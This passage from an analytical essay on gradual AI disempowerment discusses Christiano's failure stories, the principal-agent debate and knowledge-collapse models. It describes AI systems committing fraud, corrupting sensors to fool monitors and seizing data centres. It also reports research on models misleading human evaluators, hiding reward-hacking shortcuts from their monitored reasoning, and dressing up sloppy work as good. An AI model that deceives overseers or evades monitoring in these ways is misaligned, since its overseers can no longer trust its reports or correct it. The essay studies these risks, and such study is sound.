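In a 2021 interview with the AI researcher Daniel Filan, Christiano described what patching might look like. He compared an AI system to an employee who cares only about getting good performance reviews. If the employee deceives his boss about what happened this week, she can start basing his reviews partly on what she learns over the following month. This fixes every problem seen so far, but the remaining ones are always slower or more elaborate than anything in past experience. Eventually people can check on AI systems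 only through other AI systems, which also act only to get good reviews.

Filan asked why people would rely on a remedy that predictably left them open to disaster. Christiano answered that relying on it might not look foolish at the time. The systems would have behaved well for years, and whether they were capable of much worse deception would be a complicated empirical question. People might be vaguely worried without knowing what to do about it, and using less AI would be expensive.

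At the patching stage, lost comprehension probably passes the test for a cause of disempowerment. People in the essay keep correcting the proxies until the task becomes too hard for them, and losing that ability helps bring about what follows. The original cause is strong optimization of measurable goals, which produces the faults. People can lose comprehension without forgetting anything, because the system can become too complex for what they know.

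Later in the scenario, the role of lost comprehension is less clear. Christiano predicts popular movements for reform but expects them to be poorly directed, which suggests that better understanding would still help. But he also says that countries that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily, and that the combined efforts of millions of AI systems with simple goals will eventually work against any major attempt to fix the problem. People who regained a full understanding would still face both obstacles.

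### Whether this is an ordinary agency problem

Long before AI, people employed others whose work they could not fully observe. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal hires an agent who has his own interests and knows things she doesn't. He may be able to get more out of the arrangement than she would otherwise have to pay, and the extra amount is called an agency rent.

The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, read Part I as claiming that such problems would become catastrophic as AI improved, which he found implausible. If people used agents to do twice as much, he expected them to lose about twice as much to agency problems, which would still leave them ahead. He knew of nothing in the large literature on agency problems to suggest that smarter agents are worse for their principals, other things being equal. Economists usually assume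 that agents are perfectly rational, and the rents in their models are still typically modest. Hanson doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch who needed help running a kingdom would do better with stupider ministers. He put the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents, and he said it did not. He thinks AI systems could gain wealth through ordinary rents, which would give people a competitor they didn't have before. People might well be richer and still have a smaller share of influence over the future. He compared this to the rise of China, which he thinks makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

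This reply answers much of Hanson's objection, because people who gain from every transaction with AI could still be disempowered. The town might double its income yet lose all say over the factory. But the reply fits poorly with the essay's prediction that companies will commit extortion and theft, which sound like much more than ordinary rents. It also makes Part I less alarming for anyone who cares more about living well than about humanity's share of influence.

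Carlier and Davidson conclude that the literature offers little evidence about the scenario either way. They searched extensively and consulted specialists but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. In most models, the principal also knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett told them it would be easy to write a model in which a principal unknowingly rewards a harmful action. He suggested that economists pay little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows immediately from the assumptions.

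A principal who knows all of the agent's options still has much of the comprehension that people lose in Part I, so the modest rents in the standard models are weak evidence about what would happen without it. The child ruler example is weak evidence for the same reason, since the child would normally have relatives, rival ministers and perhaps a parliament to judge whether a minister was serving the kingdom. The child's position would be much worse if only ministers understood the ministers' work.

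In a comment on their article, Hanson objected that he had only said where the burden of proof lay. He argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so anyone who thinks this matters especially for AI should build models that show it. A model can be useful even if its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand. His demand seems reasonable. His original essay lists conditions that make agency problems harder, including hidden actions, unreliable information about outcomes, and agents who can easily coordinate. A loss of comprehension would make the first two worse, and economists might be able to estimate the resulting losses. Competition could ease agency problems, since AI systems are easy to copy and a principal could choose the one that demanded least.

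In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) raised a different objection to Hanson, that principal-agent models assume institutions can enforce contracts against the agent. Carlier and Davidson think that people would promptly notice if they could not enforce contracts with AI and would stop using it. But people might not notice if they could not tell whether the AI had done what they asked, and by the time they did, it might be very hard to stop.

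More recent writers have used the comparison constructively. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) applies the economics and common law of agency to AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes a similar case for groups of AI agents that delegate to one another, since each may know things the others do not. So even if Part I does describe an agency problem, it may be an unusually difficult one.

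### How capable the systems would have to be

In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Richard Ngo (2021) doubted that trial and error on simple measures could do what Christiano describes. To suppress evidence of police failures for years, despite opposition from people looking for it, an AI system would need a broad understanding of society and the ability to plan far ahead. Ngo thought this sounded more like the familiar danger of a highly capable AI with the wrong goals. He also saw no strong reason for such a system to pursue only what was easy to measure. If it understood the world that well, developers might be able to train it to follow instructions in general, including vague ones.

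Christiano replied in the comments that he had never meant to describe narrow or simple systems. In his scenario, the AI understands what it is doing, but people don't, so they can only try several systems and keep the one whose results look best. People therefore lack an important kind of understanding from the beginning, and more intelligent machines would not by themselves supply it. Later, people also lose the ability to make up for this by correcting the measures.

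Ngo distinguished the feedback developers use to train a system from the evidence people use to judge it once it is working. Training requires a lot of feedback, so each piece has to be cheap. People can afford much more expensive checks on a finished system, and one participant in the discussion suggested that these might cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Ngo argued that a system would not learn to game these checks if developers had never trained it on them. People would then have an independent check, like the household survey on crime.

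Christiano expected the difference to be much smaller. Developers might, for instance, collect and train on 10,000 historical examples of plans that took a year. They would also look for training methods that produced good results on the difficult measurements, which were their best evidence of success, and those measurements would gradually become targets. In his view, easy and difficult measurements are basically the same kind of thing, whereas people can hardly even define what they really want.

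Ngo answered that choosing between systems by their results over a year or more is too slow to shape them much, and that most improvement comes from deliberate design and from trials lasting days or weeks. He became much more sympathetic to Christiano's argument once he realized it concerned more complex systems than he had thought, but they did not settle how AI would generalize from its training. The answer matters a good deal for patching. If Ngo is right, people could keep using checks that the systems had never trained on to find faults, whereas if Christiano is right, each new check would be useful for a while and then need replacing.

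A reliable check can show that something is wrong, but people still have to find out how it happened. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, observes that outsiders can usually make some sense of human institutions, so officials who tamper with measurements risk being caught. Officials were eventually caught doing this with CompStat, the New York police department's system of management by crime statistics. Clarke thought it might be harder to catch machine-learning systems doing the same.

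The AI researcher Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments, arguing that researchers can inspect a neural network much more thoroughly than a human brain, so an institution that replaced its staff one by one with AI systems might be about as easy to understand as before. Another commenter pointed out that people can ask a newspaper editor why an article is on the front page, which is easier than working out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post. Clarke accepted that Shah's argument might hold if AI systems took over existing human jobs, but replied that dividing an institution into those jobs suits human workers, who need training and earn trust slowly. If AI systems worked better in some other arrangement, competition could push institutions to adopt it even if people found it harder to follow.

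## From judging designs to judging by results

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano claims that patching eventually becomes too hard for people, but he does not show it happening. He depicted this two years later in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), an informal piece of fiction narrated by people who are losing track of the economy around them. The failure is "outer" because the AI systems learn to pursue exactly what their developers rewarded, and the fault lies in that reward. The developers rewarded results that people would approve of when they looked back, and such results can look good without being good.

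In Christiano's story, people notice problems, take them seriously and fix them, which is a more sensible response than he expects from real society. The story is a useful test of what lost comprehension does because plain negligence cannot explain the outcome.

### The end of inspection

At first, AI systems run factories and warehouses, write code, invest money and design military drones. Investors can't tell whether the boom is a bubble, but they can see huge solar farms going up, and people broadly understand what is being built and why. They control it in the usual ways, as owners, customers and voters. War is already an exception, because military planners expect that nobody will be able to follow a fast battle between automated drones. The American defense establishment wants the boom to go at least as fast at home as in China, because a lag of a few years could make the United States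 irrelevant.

At that speed, the people who approve the designs soon stop understanding them. Developers used to train an AI system to produce factory plans that looked good to an engineer, but they can't do this once engineers no longer know what the robots in a factory are doing or how a plan trades quality against cost. The case for an investment then depends on strange predictions about the whole economy over the next six months. People still decide whether to build the factory, but they can learn very little from the plan itself.

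People can no longer judge a proposal in advance, so they start judging by results. They can still recognise a good outcome, such as Amazon paying its shareholders, customers liking the products, account balances going up, or American cities surviving the simulated wars. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano compares this to selecting an organism only by how well it does, not by how it makes its decisions.

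### Frauds and more cameras

Some of the good results turn out to be fraudulent. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out only when trying to withdraw it. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no actual revenue behind it. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the messages coming out of it to make everything appear fine.

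These problems are not hard to fix. Developers penalize the adviser heavily whenever a fraud later comes to light, and they replace audited figures with corrected ones. They use satellites to check on the city. Then people audit the auditors and put cameras in their offices, plus a hundred more in case someone tampers with one. The AI systems learn that a good quarterly figure brings no reward if it looks suspicious a year later. People at this stage know what a fraud is and where to put a camera, so they still control what the systems are rewarded for.

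The success of these patches is part of the danger, because it leads people to hand more over to the systems. If nothing worked, accidents would pile up and people might stop using the systems.

A penalty can also teach the wrong lesson. In his talk, Christiano discusses a system that gets a low score for disabling a server. It might learn not to do such things, or to make sure nobody finds out and marks it down. Either policy would avoid the low score, and he doesn't know which one training would produce. Real systems already do something a little like the second. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a user of current AI systems reports that on large tasks that are hard to check, the systems often try to make sloppy or incomplete work look good. When they cheat on very difficult tasks, they often don't mention it, even to someone who would obviously want to know.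 This report is based on one person's experience, not a controlled experiment.

### A shutdown that people understand but do not carry out

Meanwhile, the economy keeps getting more complicated. Automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories. Chief executives spend their time deciding what to delegate, and they sound as if they understand their companies only because AI assistants supply their talking points. Academics study machines that AI has designed and contribute little of their own. The narrator compares the situation to riding a train that is already moving too fast to jump off and is still accelerating.

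People still understand enough to stop the boom by scrapping the new factories, or by leaving them idle "while experts figure out what is actually going on". But a country that did this alone would be accepting military irrelevance, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this. It would also be giving up the beautiful homes and excellent products that the boom is supplying, even though nobody can point to much harm.

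This stage poses a problem for the view that lost comprehension is what disempowers people. People can't judge a factory design, but they understand enough to make the most important decision, which is to stop building the factories, and they don't make it. Teaching every citizen how the drone factories work would not make a rival country stop building them. Competition pushes people to adopt systems faster than they can study them, and it also keeps them from stopping because they would fall too far behind. As long as the rivalry lasts, the loss of comprehension looks like a symptom of that competition.

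Understanding would matter more if the rivals could agree to stop together. One reader asked why countries couldn't use AI negotiators to broker a halt until people understood the technology better, with AI-designed surveillance to enforce it. Christiano replied that this did not seem infeasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the disaster. But each side would have to check that the other had stopped. People can probably do this while they can still tell what a factory is for, but competition keeps them from agreeing to a halt then. Later in the story, they no longer understand enough to check.

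Christiano now says that the same obstacle already exists. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports on the lectures he gave in Toronto that November, where he said that AI companies push on even when they recognise problems, because they think someone else will go ahead if they don't. He especially fears that the United States will decide that further development is unsafe only after important AI technology has reached an adversary. In a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he adds that if a lab held back a very powerful system for safety reasons, there is a good chance that someone would steal it or that it would leak. He wants developers to slow down now, until they have what they would need to slow down later. The people in his story could have done this before the train picked up speed, but they had little reason to then.

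### Rules that nobody can follow

As drones spread, they can do serious harm that nobody can trace to a legal owner. Any city without good automated defenses risks theft, kidnapping and extortion. Governments respond with regulations that succeed in making attacks easier to attribute. People know that the system involves many more cameras and some complicated bookkeeping, and that somebody will have to answer for any damage a drone does, but they do not know how the system ensures this.

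From then on, AI systems do most of the regulating. Automated companies, regulators and police deal with one another under rules that change constantly, and treaties between states become just as obscure. Scholars study the treaties the way biologists study an organism, with little hope of understanding them. People can tell whether a proposal would make their country less competitive, and they strongly prefer ones that wouldn't. They have little control beyond that and could not draft an alternative.

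People are healthier and better educated than before, and superb AI tutors explain to them what is happening in the world, but the world changes faster than they can learn about it.

The people in the story take the absence of deaths as evidence that the treaties work. A reader asked how they could know even this, since newspaper readers already have to trust their sources about events in distant countries. In the story this trust matters more and more, because machines now build the sensors and the communications systems that carry the news.

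### Watchdogs and blind cameras

For a while, AI watchdogs can also explain why a development is likely to cause trouble, and people act on the explanations. Gradually people lose the ability to tell real warnings from false ones. A system trained to look for frightening stories will always find some. To investigate a claim, people can use ordinary AI auditors that find nothing wrong, or more skeptical ones that always find a problem but can never demonstrate it in terms people understand. If people take a factory apart, they find huge numbers of incomprehensible robots. They can follow a component along the supply chain without learning what it is for.

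They still have the authority to open the factory and order an inquiry, but like Wiener's operator they can't tell when to step in. Only another AI system can tell them whether the factory is making widgets or weapons, and that system was rewarded in training when there was no trouble. Gibbs reports that in the 2026 lectures Christiano added that a hostile AI system could deliberately make matters worse. If a government tried to shut AI down, the system could leave people unsure whether AI, the government or the technology companies were really to blame.

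If the cameras were going to record a disaster, people would see it in the forecasts and prevent it, so the disaster that happens appears in no report. Machines plant security flaws in the sensors, disrupt communications, and destroy some sensors too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize the data centers, replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever", and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Asked what happens to everyone else, Christiano thought the machines would most likely either kill people incidentally while taking over the sensors or use a tiny fraction of their resources to keep people alive and happy but powerless.

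### Why people cannot build better sensors

The experts in the story are not surprised by the ending, and they don't think one more warning would have saved them. They needed better sensors but didn't know how to make them. AI could build new ones, but here too people could score its designs only by what they already measured. Rewarding a system for predicting what a hundred cameras will show gives it no incentive to report a kind of tampering that none of them would catch.

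A new kind of sensor therefore has to begin with a person who either anticipates a problem or recognises a true warning about one. People were always rather slow at this, and by the end they are far too slow to keep up with the automated economy.

A reader wondered whether people could keep up for longer by enhancing their own intelligence. Christiano thought this would delay the catastrophe and speed up the search for a solution, but that the delay would be less valuable than it seems. If growth is accelerating toward an explosion in 2045 and the catastrophe would otherwise come in 2040, enhancement could delay it by only a few calendar years, so slow human institutions would get little extra time to catch up.

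At this stage, the loss of comprehension is a cause. If people could still anticipate new kinds of failure as fast as the economy produced them, they would keep adding sensors in time and the seizure would show up in a forecast, even with equally fierce competition and equally capable machines. They would need to keep the most demanding grade of comprehension, the ability to change a system.

The same slowness somewhat supports the idea that the loss of comprehension is a point of no return. If every government agreed to a halt after the watchdogs had become useless, they would have to rely on machines to report which other machines had stopped. The halt might still work, since obedient machines could stand idle for decades while people relearned what the machines were for. The events in the story become clearly irreversible only when the machines use force, and after that even a person who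 understood everything could not get into the data centers.

Christiano also doesn't think that lost comprehension is enough to cause the damage. In the talk, he says it is "not inherently bad" if only AI understands some things. Even in the futures he hopes for, AI systems monitor other AI systems and could overthrow people if they all wanted to. But in those futures they don't want to, and people have good reason to be confident of this before they depend on it.

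### Whether the machines could keep it secret

Several readers doubted that such a large deception could succeed. One asked why an inspector AI wouldn't earn an enormous reward by exposing it. Christiano agreed that people would train systems to explain such risks if anyone could understand the explanations. The plan must therefore not look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. It might depend on tiny machines or on the behavior of many interacting computer systems, which people could check only with a prohibitively expensive experiment. He considers this one way the story is more pessimistic than his usual view.

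The argument depends heavily on this answer, which requires that machines be able to plan something no honest machine could make clear to a person. Christiano only sketches what such a plan would be. Methods for getting AI to report what it knows, discussed later, are meant to prevent this gap between what machines can plan and what people can understand.

Another reader pointed out that today's technology is already enormously complex, yet somebody understands each layer of it, and reports would still show how much performance a machine gave for its cost. Christiano replied that the understanding such reports provide is the kind that scares him, because they are a poor way to learn about rare failures of the whole system, and efforts to eliminate near misses may only turn them into full catastrophes. A third reader objected that a car is a box with wheels and an engine, and that an AI system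 would struggle to hide a gun in the steering wheel, especially if other suppliers made the parts. That seems right about cars, and people would probably still understand familiar products long after they had lost track of financial markets or sensor networks.

Christiano's story reminded one reader of the run-up to the 2007–08 financial crisis, when even specialists admitted that they did not fully understand products that were making a lot of money. The comparison supports the story's early stages better than its late ones. Before the crisis, people did buy what they couldn't assess because the results looked good, but the losses eventually appeared in the accounts, whereas in Christiano's ending no honest accounts remain to show them.

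Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, doubted that society would reach the story's ending, because he expected political factions and governments to drive people collectively insane with AI-powered propaganda first. Christiano answered that people would have AI systems to screen their messages, and that a defender as capable as the attacker should be able to recognise a message designed to manipulate. Dai replied that this might not work for philosophical arguments about how to live, where neither the person nor the assistant can tell a true conclusion from a false one. Christiano hoped that people could put off such questions until the dangerous period was over. Dai also asked why researchers don't use AI to improve alignment, for example by having systems criticise one another's proposals. Christiano said that they do, and that the systems in the story are products of such methods, which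 in this version are not good enough.

Other readers asked why the AI systems all seem to be on the same side. Christiano said that they compete constantly, as the marketing systems of rival burger chains would. But many of them would do well in a world where people were deceived, so they may help bring it about with or without an explicit agreement. He said that every machine in the story is pursuing something its owner does not want, whereas in Andrew Critch's "production web", discussed later, competition between companies causes more of the harm.

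### How likely Christiano thinks the story is

Christiano does not present this story as his main forecast. In it, AI alignment is harder than he expects, society copes better, and the outcome is worse, each at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile. He is skeptical that society would be so competent and unified, and thinks it quite likely that things would be a mess much earlier, with AI systems committing fraud everywhere while people yelled at each other. He also thinks one of the least realistic parts of the story is that the systems learn exactly the goal their developers trained. Systems with other goals would probably turn on people sooner, and would not need to corrupt all the sensors if they could prevent anyone from taking back what they controlled. These doubts are stronger reasons to question a long, orderly decline in understanding than to question whether disaster would happen.

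He found the story significantly less scary if progress was slower, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. In 2021 he guessed that going from a "kind of weird" world to explosive growth would take between 3 and 30 years. The story is set near the 3-year end, which he thought a bit fast. One reader who reviewed the story thought something like it, though probably slower, was more likely than a disaster caused by a single rogue project.

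He has since come to expect much faster progress. In the 2026 lectures, according to Gibbs, he described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. He told Patel that without a slowdown there was about a one-in-three chance, within a year, of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as saying that if development continues as fast as possible, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip".

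By his own reasoning in 2021, such speed makes the danger greater, but it also makes the danger less likely to unfold as the story describes. The story requires years in which AI runs the factories, patches succeed, and people get used to judging by results. If a superhuman system emerged from a laboratory within a few months, people could lose control of the economy while they still understood most of it.

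## How reliance on proxies and declining understanding reinforce each other

In Christiano's story, people fall behind mainly because the economy outgrows their understanding, however hard they study it. If progress is slower than he now expects, there is also time for reliance on results to erode that understanding. People who judge by results do less of the work themselves and learn less from it, so they become worse at telling whether the results mean anything and have to rely on them even more.

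One turn of this loop in the battery factory could start with engineers who cannot follow how the AI system runs the coating line. They therefore judge it by its costs and by how many cells fail a test at the end of the line. The system finds thousands of small adjustments that lower both numbers. Some improve the batteries while others only help them pass the test, and together they make the line harder to follow. The company now needs fewer engineers and stops taking apprentices. Two years later, customers' batteries begin to fail early. The remaining engineers don't know the line well enough to design a better test, so they let the system propose one and accept it because the complaints stop.

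Such a loop can level off on its own. If each cycle reduces people's understanding by much less than the one before, they will end up understanding somewhat less than they used to and stay there. They will keep losing understanding until little is left if each cycle reduces it by as much as the last or more. Which of these happens depends on how strongly each step leads to the next, and people could break the loop at several points.

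### Measures in place of reasons

People switch from understanding reasons to checking measures largely because understanding takes longer. An engineer might need a month to work out why a new coating schedule is better, but only a minute to read the failure rate. Once an AI system proposes changes every day, a company that insists on understanding each one will be slow. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, and perhaps unable to compete at all.

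Judging by results is often sensible when someone else can assess the reasons behind them. A patient may reasonably choose a surgeon by her survival rates, because other surgeons understand the operations and could notice if she were turning away the sickest patients to improve her figures. Reliance on proxies and declining understanding start to reinforce each other when nobody can make such checks.

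To slow the switch from understanding designs to judging them by results, a regulator could require every company in an industry to explain a design before using it, so that no company gained an advantage by skipping the explanation. A cheaper method would be for each company to pick one change in a hundred at random and study it thoroughly. The company would still judge most changes by their results, but it would learn how often those results were misleading, and its engineers would stay in practice. Both methods fail once a design is too complex for anyone to understand, however long they study it.

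### Systems that learn to look good

Optimizing a system for a measure does nothing to keep the system simple. If a complicated design scores slightly better than a simple one, optimization selects the complicated one. If the measure is people's approval, optimization can also select for whatever sways their judgment.

An experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show both effects. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. The researchers trained small language models this way on two tasks, then asked people to judge the answers without telling them whether each came from before or after the training.

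In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, with the model arguing for one of them. They were wrong 42.9 percent of the time before the training and 58.5 percent afterward, which is worse than chance. With a different training reward, their error rate rose from 40.8 to 48.2 percent. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and their error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. They approved programs more often after the training, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct.

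The programming task also suggested how this happened. The training rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in a larger set, because the researchers had noticed that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests. After the training, the programs had more tangled logic and fewer separate, labeled parts. The students found them hard to read, so they relied on writing tests, the kind of check the training had already taught the model to pass. Wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the full set. Before the training, the model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but it passed 58.3 percent and its mistake was easy to find.

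This evidence is much weaker than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimizing a model for people's approval gives it an incentive to mislead people. But the original experiments are not good evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and at most show what can happen when training optimizes a badly flawed measure.

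Even taken at face value, the experiment covers only part of the loop. The students made more mistakes because the programs were harder to judge, not because they had forgotten how to program, and they would presumably have done as well as before on the old programs. They also had only ten minutes and lacked resources that a society has, such as colleagues to consult and rival companies that would gain by exposing a bad program.

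Google described a different kind of damage in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty meant to discourage a model from earning reward without properly doing the task was accidentally applied to its written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any released model.

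During training, shortcut-related terms became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, so the penalty on the reasoning was probably responsible.

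A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working. The reasoning had been a way to find out why the model did what it did. Once it affected the reward, it became another proxy and revealed less. Google could see this because it also had evidence from the solutions.

The result fits both sides of the earlier disagreement between Ngo and Christiano about whether checks on AI would keep working. The reasoning stayed informative when it wasn't used in training, as Ngo would expect, and became less reliable when it was, as Christiano would expect. Developers can therefore protect a source of evidence by keeping it out of training, and Google cites this run as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. Keeping it out takes restraint, because a developer who sees a model planning a shortcut will be tempted to train it not to.

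This was one mistake in one small run, and the people responsible found it. It does not show how often governments or companies make similar mistakes, or whether they would notice them without a second source of evidence. It also does not show anyone's abilities declining, which the rest of the loop requires.

### Work that people no longer learn from

People learn much of what they know about a system by working on it. An engineer who traces a fault in the coating line also learns where such faults come from. If the AI system clears the fault, the line restarts sooner, but she doesn't learn this. The studies of skill loss discussed in the next section measure how large this effect is for people who already have a job.

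The effect can begin before AI can do the job. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for what happens when companies and individuals expect a task to be automated, which gives them less reason to develop human skill at it, and invest in AI instead. Suppose a student is considering six years of training to become a process engineer. The training is probably worth the cost if she expects to work for thirty years afterward, but if she expects AI to take over the job ten years from now, she will have only four years to earn the money back. A factory's owners can make the same calculation about apprenticeships.

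The expectation that AI will replace engineers can help to fulfil itself. If fewer people train as engineers, companies may later find too few to hire and have to automate the work, even if AI turns out to be worse at it than everyone had expected.

Anticipatory disinvestment would also be hard to detect. The town never trains the people who could have repaired its measures in ten years' time, but its current engineers keep their skills, so testing them would reveal no problem.

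Higher wages could counteract it. If engineers became scarce, employers would pay them more, and more students would choose the training. But those students would not be ready for six years, and they would have to believe the high wages would last. A government could act sooner by paying for the training itself or by requiring each factory to employ a minimum number of qualified engineers. The government or the factories would then be paying, perhaps for decades, for skills that no employer currently needs.

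### Repairs that fall further behind

People who learn less from the work also become worse at patching. In the earlier illustration, the number of new faults in a society's proxies grew by half every year while people's capacity to fix them stayed at 4 a year. Suppose instead that people delegate more of the work each year, and as a result their capacity falls from 4 faults in the first year to 3 in the second, 2 in the third and 1 in the fourth (these numbers are also invented).

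| Year | New faults | Faults people can fix | Backlog at the end of the year | Backlog if people could still fix 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6.75 | 1 | 8.25 | 3.25 |

After four years, the backlog is 8.25 faults instead of 3.25. Lost capacity accounts for the additional 5, so it passes the test for a cause in this illustration. The other 3.25 would have accumulated even if people had kept all their skills, because the faults were multiplying.

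In the second year, people can fix one fault fewer than before, but no backlog forms. Anyone looking at the figures would conclude that the society had more repair capacity than it needed, and might well recommend further cuts. Falling capacity would eventually cause a backlog even if the system were not becoming more complex. If only 2 new faults appeared each year, the first backlog would form in the fourth year.

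AI might find and repair the faults that people no longer can, but those people would be poor judges of its repairs. Keeping a group of people who find and repair faults without AI could break the loop, because the AI's repairs could be judged against theirs. The group would look wasteful while everything was going well.

### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models when a decline in learning would cause further decline. The model separates general knowledge from knowledge of a particular case. A doctor, for example, needs to know both how a disease works and what symptoms a patient has. In the model, knowledge of the case has no value without general knowledge, but general knowledge may have some value on its own.

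People learn about their own case and about the general problem through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and also learns something that would help other programmers if she wrote it up. She gets the full benefit of the repair but almost none of the write-up's, so she decides how hard to work without considering what others would learn. The AI in the model gives advice only about particular cases. The advice is honest, and people who use it and put in less effort are better off at first, but the community as a whole learns less.

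General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. Let *X* be its precision, which is higher when people's errors are smaller. If people's learning adds an amount *C* and the world then changes by a random amount with variance *V*, the precision in the next period, *X′*, satisfies

1/*X′* = *V* + 1/(*X* + *C*)

Suppose *V* = 1. A community that starts at *X* = 0.5 and adds 0.5 every period stays at 0.5. If AI advice leads people to add only 0.2 each period, *X* falls to about 0.36 and stays there. In the full model, *X* would fall further, because general knowledge makes it worthwhile to study one's own case. As general knowledge declines, people put in less effort and add even less than 0.2.

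Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how sharply people cut their effort when the return falls. With an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent fall in the return to effort reduces effort by about 2 percent. When general knowledge is already scarce, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter. If the elasticity is 2, people's actual effort falls only to a half, so knowledge recovers. Knowledge continues to shrink if the elasticity is 6, because effort then falls to an eighth. The threshold between recovery and continued decline is an elasticity of 4.

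Below that line, general knowledge settles at a single level, which more accurate AI lowers without creating a trap. Above the line, there is a tipping point: a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps a good deal of it, and one that starts with too little eventually loses it all. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Past a certain accuracy, the community eventually loses all its general knowledge however much it started with, so the long-run level can drop suddenly to zero as the AI crosses that threshold.

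In this model, under a mild technical assumption, improving the accuracy of advice beyond a certain level reduces people's long-run welfare. Acemoglu and colleagues also examine the case where people share knowledge extremely well. They find that whenever there is a tipping point, the best level of accuracy is more than four fifths of the way to the level that causes collapse. A regulator who aimed for the best level but slightly misjudged the threshold could therefore cause a collapse.

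By contrast, better sharing of what people learn always helps in the model. It makes each person's effort more useful to others, and the larger stock of general knowledge encourages everyone to learn more. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the way AI systems pool knowledge also matters. If such a system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of conditions. Local systems trained on nearby or specialized data do improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse in at least one respect.

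Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar describe a 2025 model by Ide in which companies can automate entry-level tasks, which gives novices less chance to learn from experts what nobody writes down. In the model, this can reduce long-run growth.

### How far the model applies

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) makes several objections to the collapse model. The most serious is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort on which the result depends. Without that measurement, we can't tell from the model whether a society would lose some or all of its general knowledge. The elasticity probably varies between fields. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that medicine requires a minimum number of years of training, which limits how far doctors can cut their effort. A field where people can choose how much to learn would be more fragile.

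Another objection in the same critique is that the model does not allow AI to produce general knowledge, an assumption that looks less realistic as AI does more of its own research. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension where AI can generate new knowledge but cannot perfectly replace human effort, and a collapse then leaves some general knowledge in place. But the objection gives more reason to think that people will still make good decisions than that they will understand them. If AI discovers a treatment and doctors apply it successfully, general knowledge in the model stays high, even if no doctor can tell why the treatment works or when it will stop working.

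Some evidence suggests that people are sharing less of what they learn. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 percent decline in knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions, and Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the drop in activity there to people asking AI instead. The decline matches the part of the model in which private help displaces public learning. But it does not show that programmers know less, since someone who gets a good answer from AI may learn as much as she would have from the website. The critique also notes that people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting collapse, though few earlier technologies offered advice on almost any particular case.

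Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike and that generations do not overlap. Real societies include older people who can pass on what they know, and she argues that adding them would change the model's stability results. Older people would certainly slow a collapse, but they would prevent one only if the young learned enough to replace them, and anticipatory disinvestment gives the young less reason to do so.

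The model also leaves out half of the loop. Its AI gives honest advice of known accuracy, so nobody mistakes a good score for a good result, and there are no proxies to repair. If the system had learned to make its advice look better than it was, people would presumably cut their effort even further. People in the model don't lose influence either, since they still make their own decisions after a collapse, although they make worse ones.

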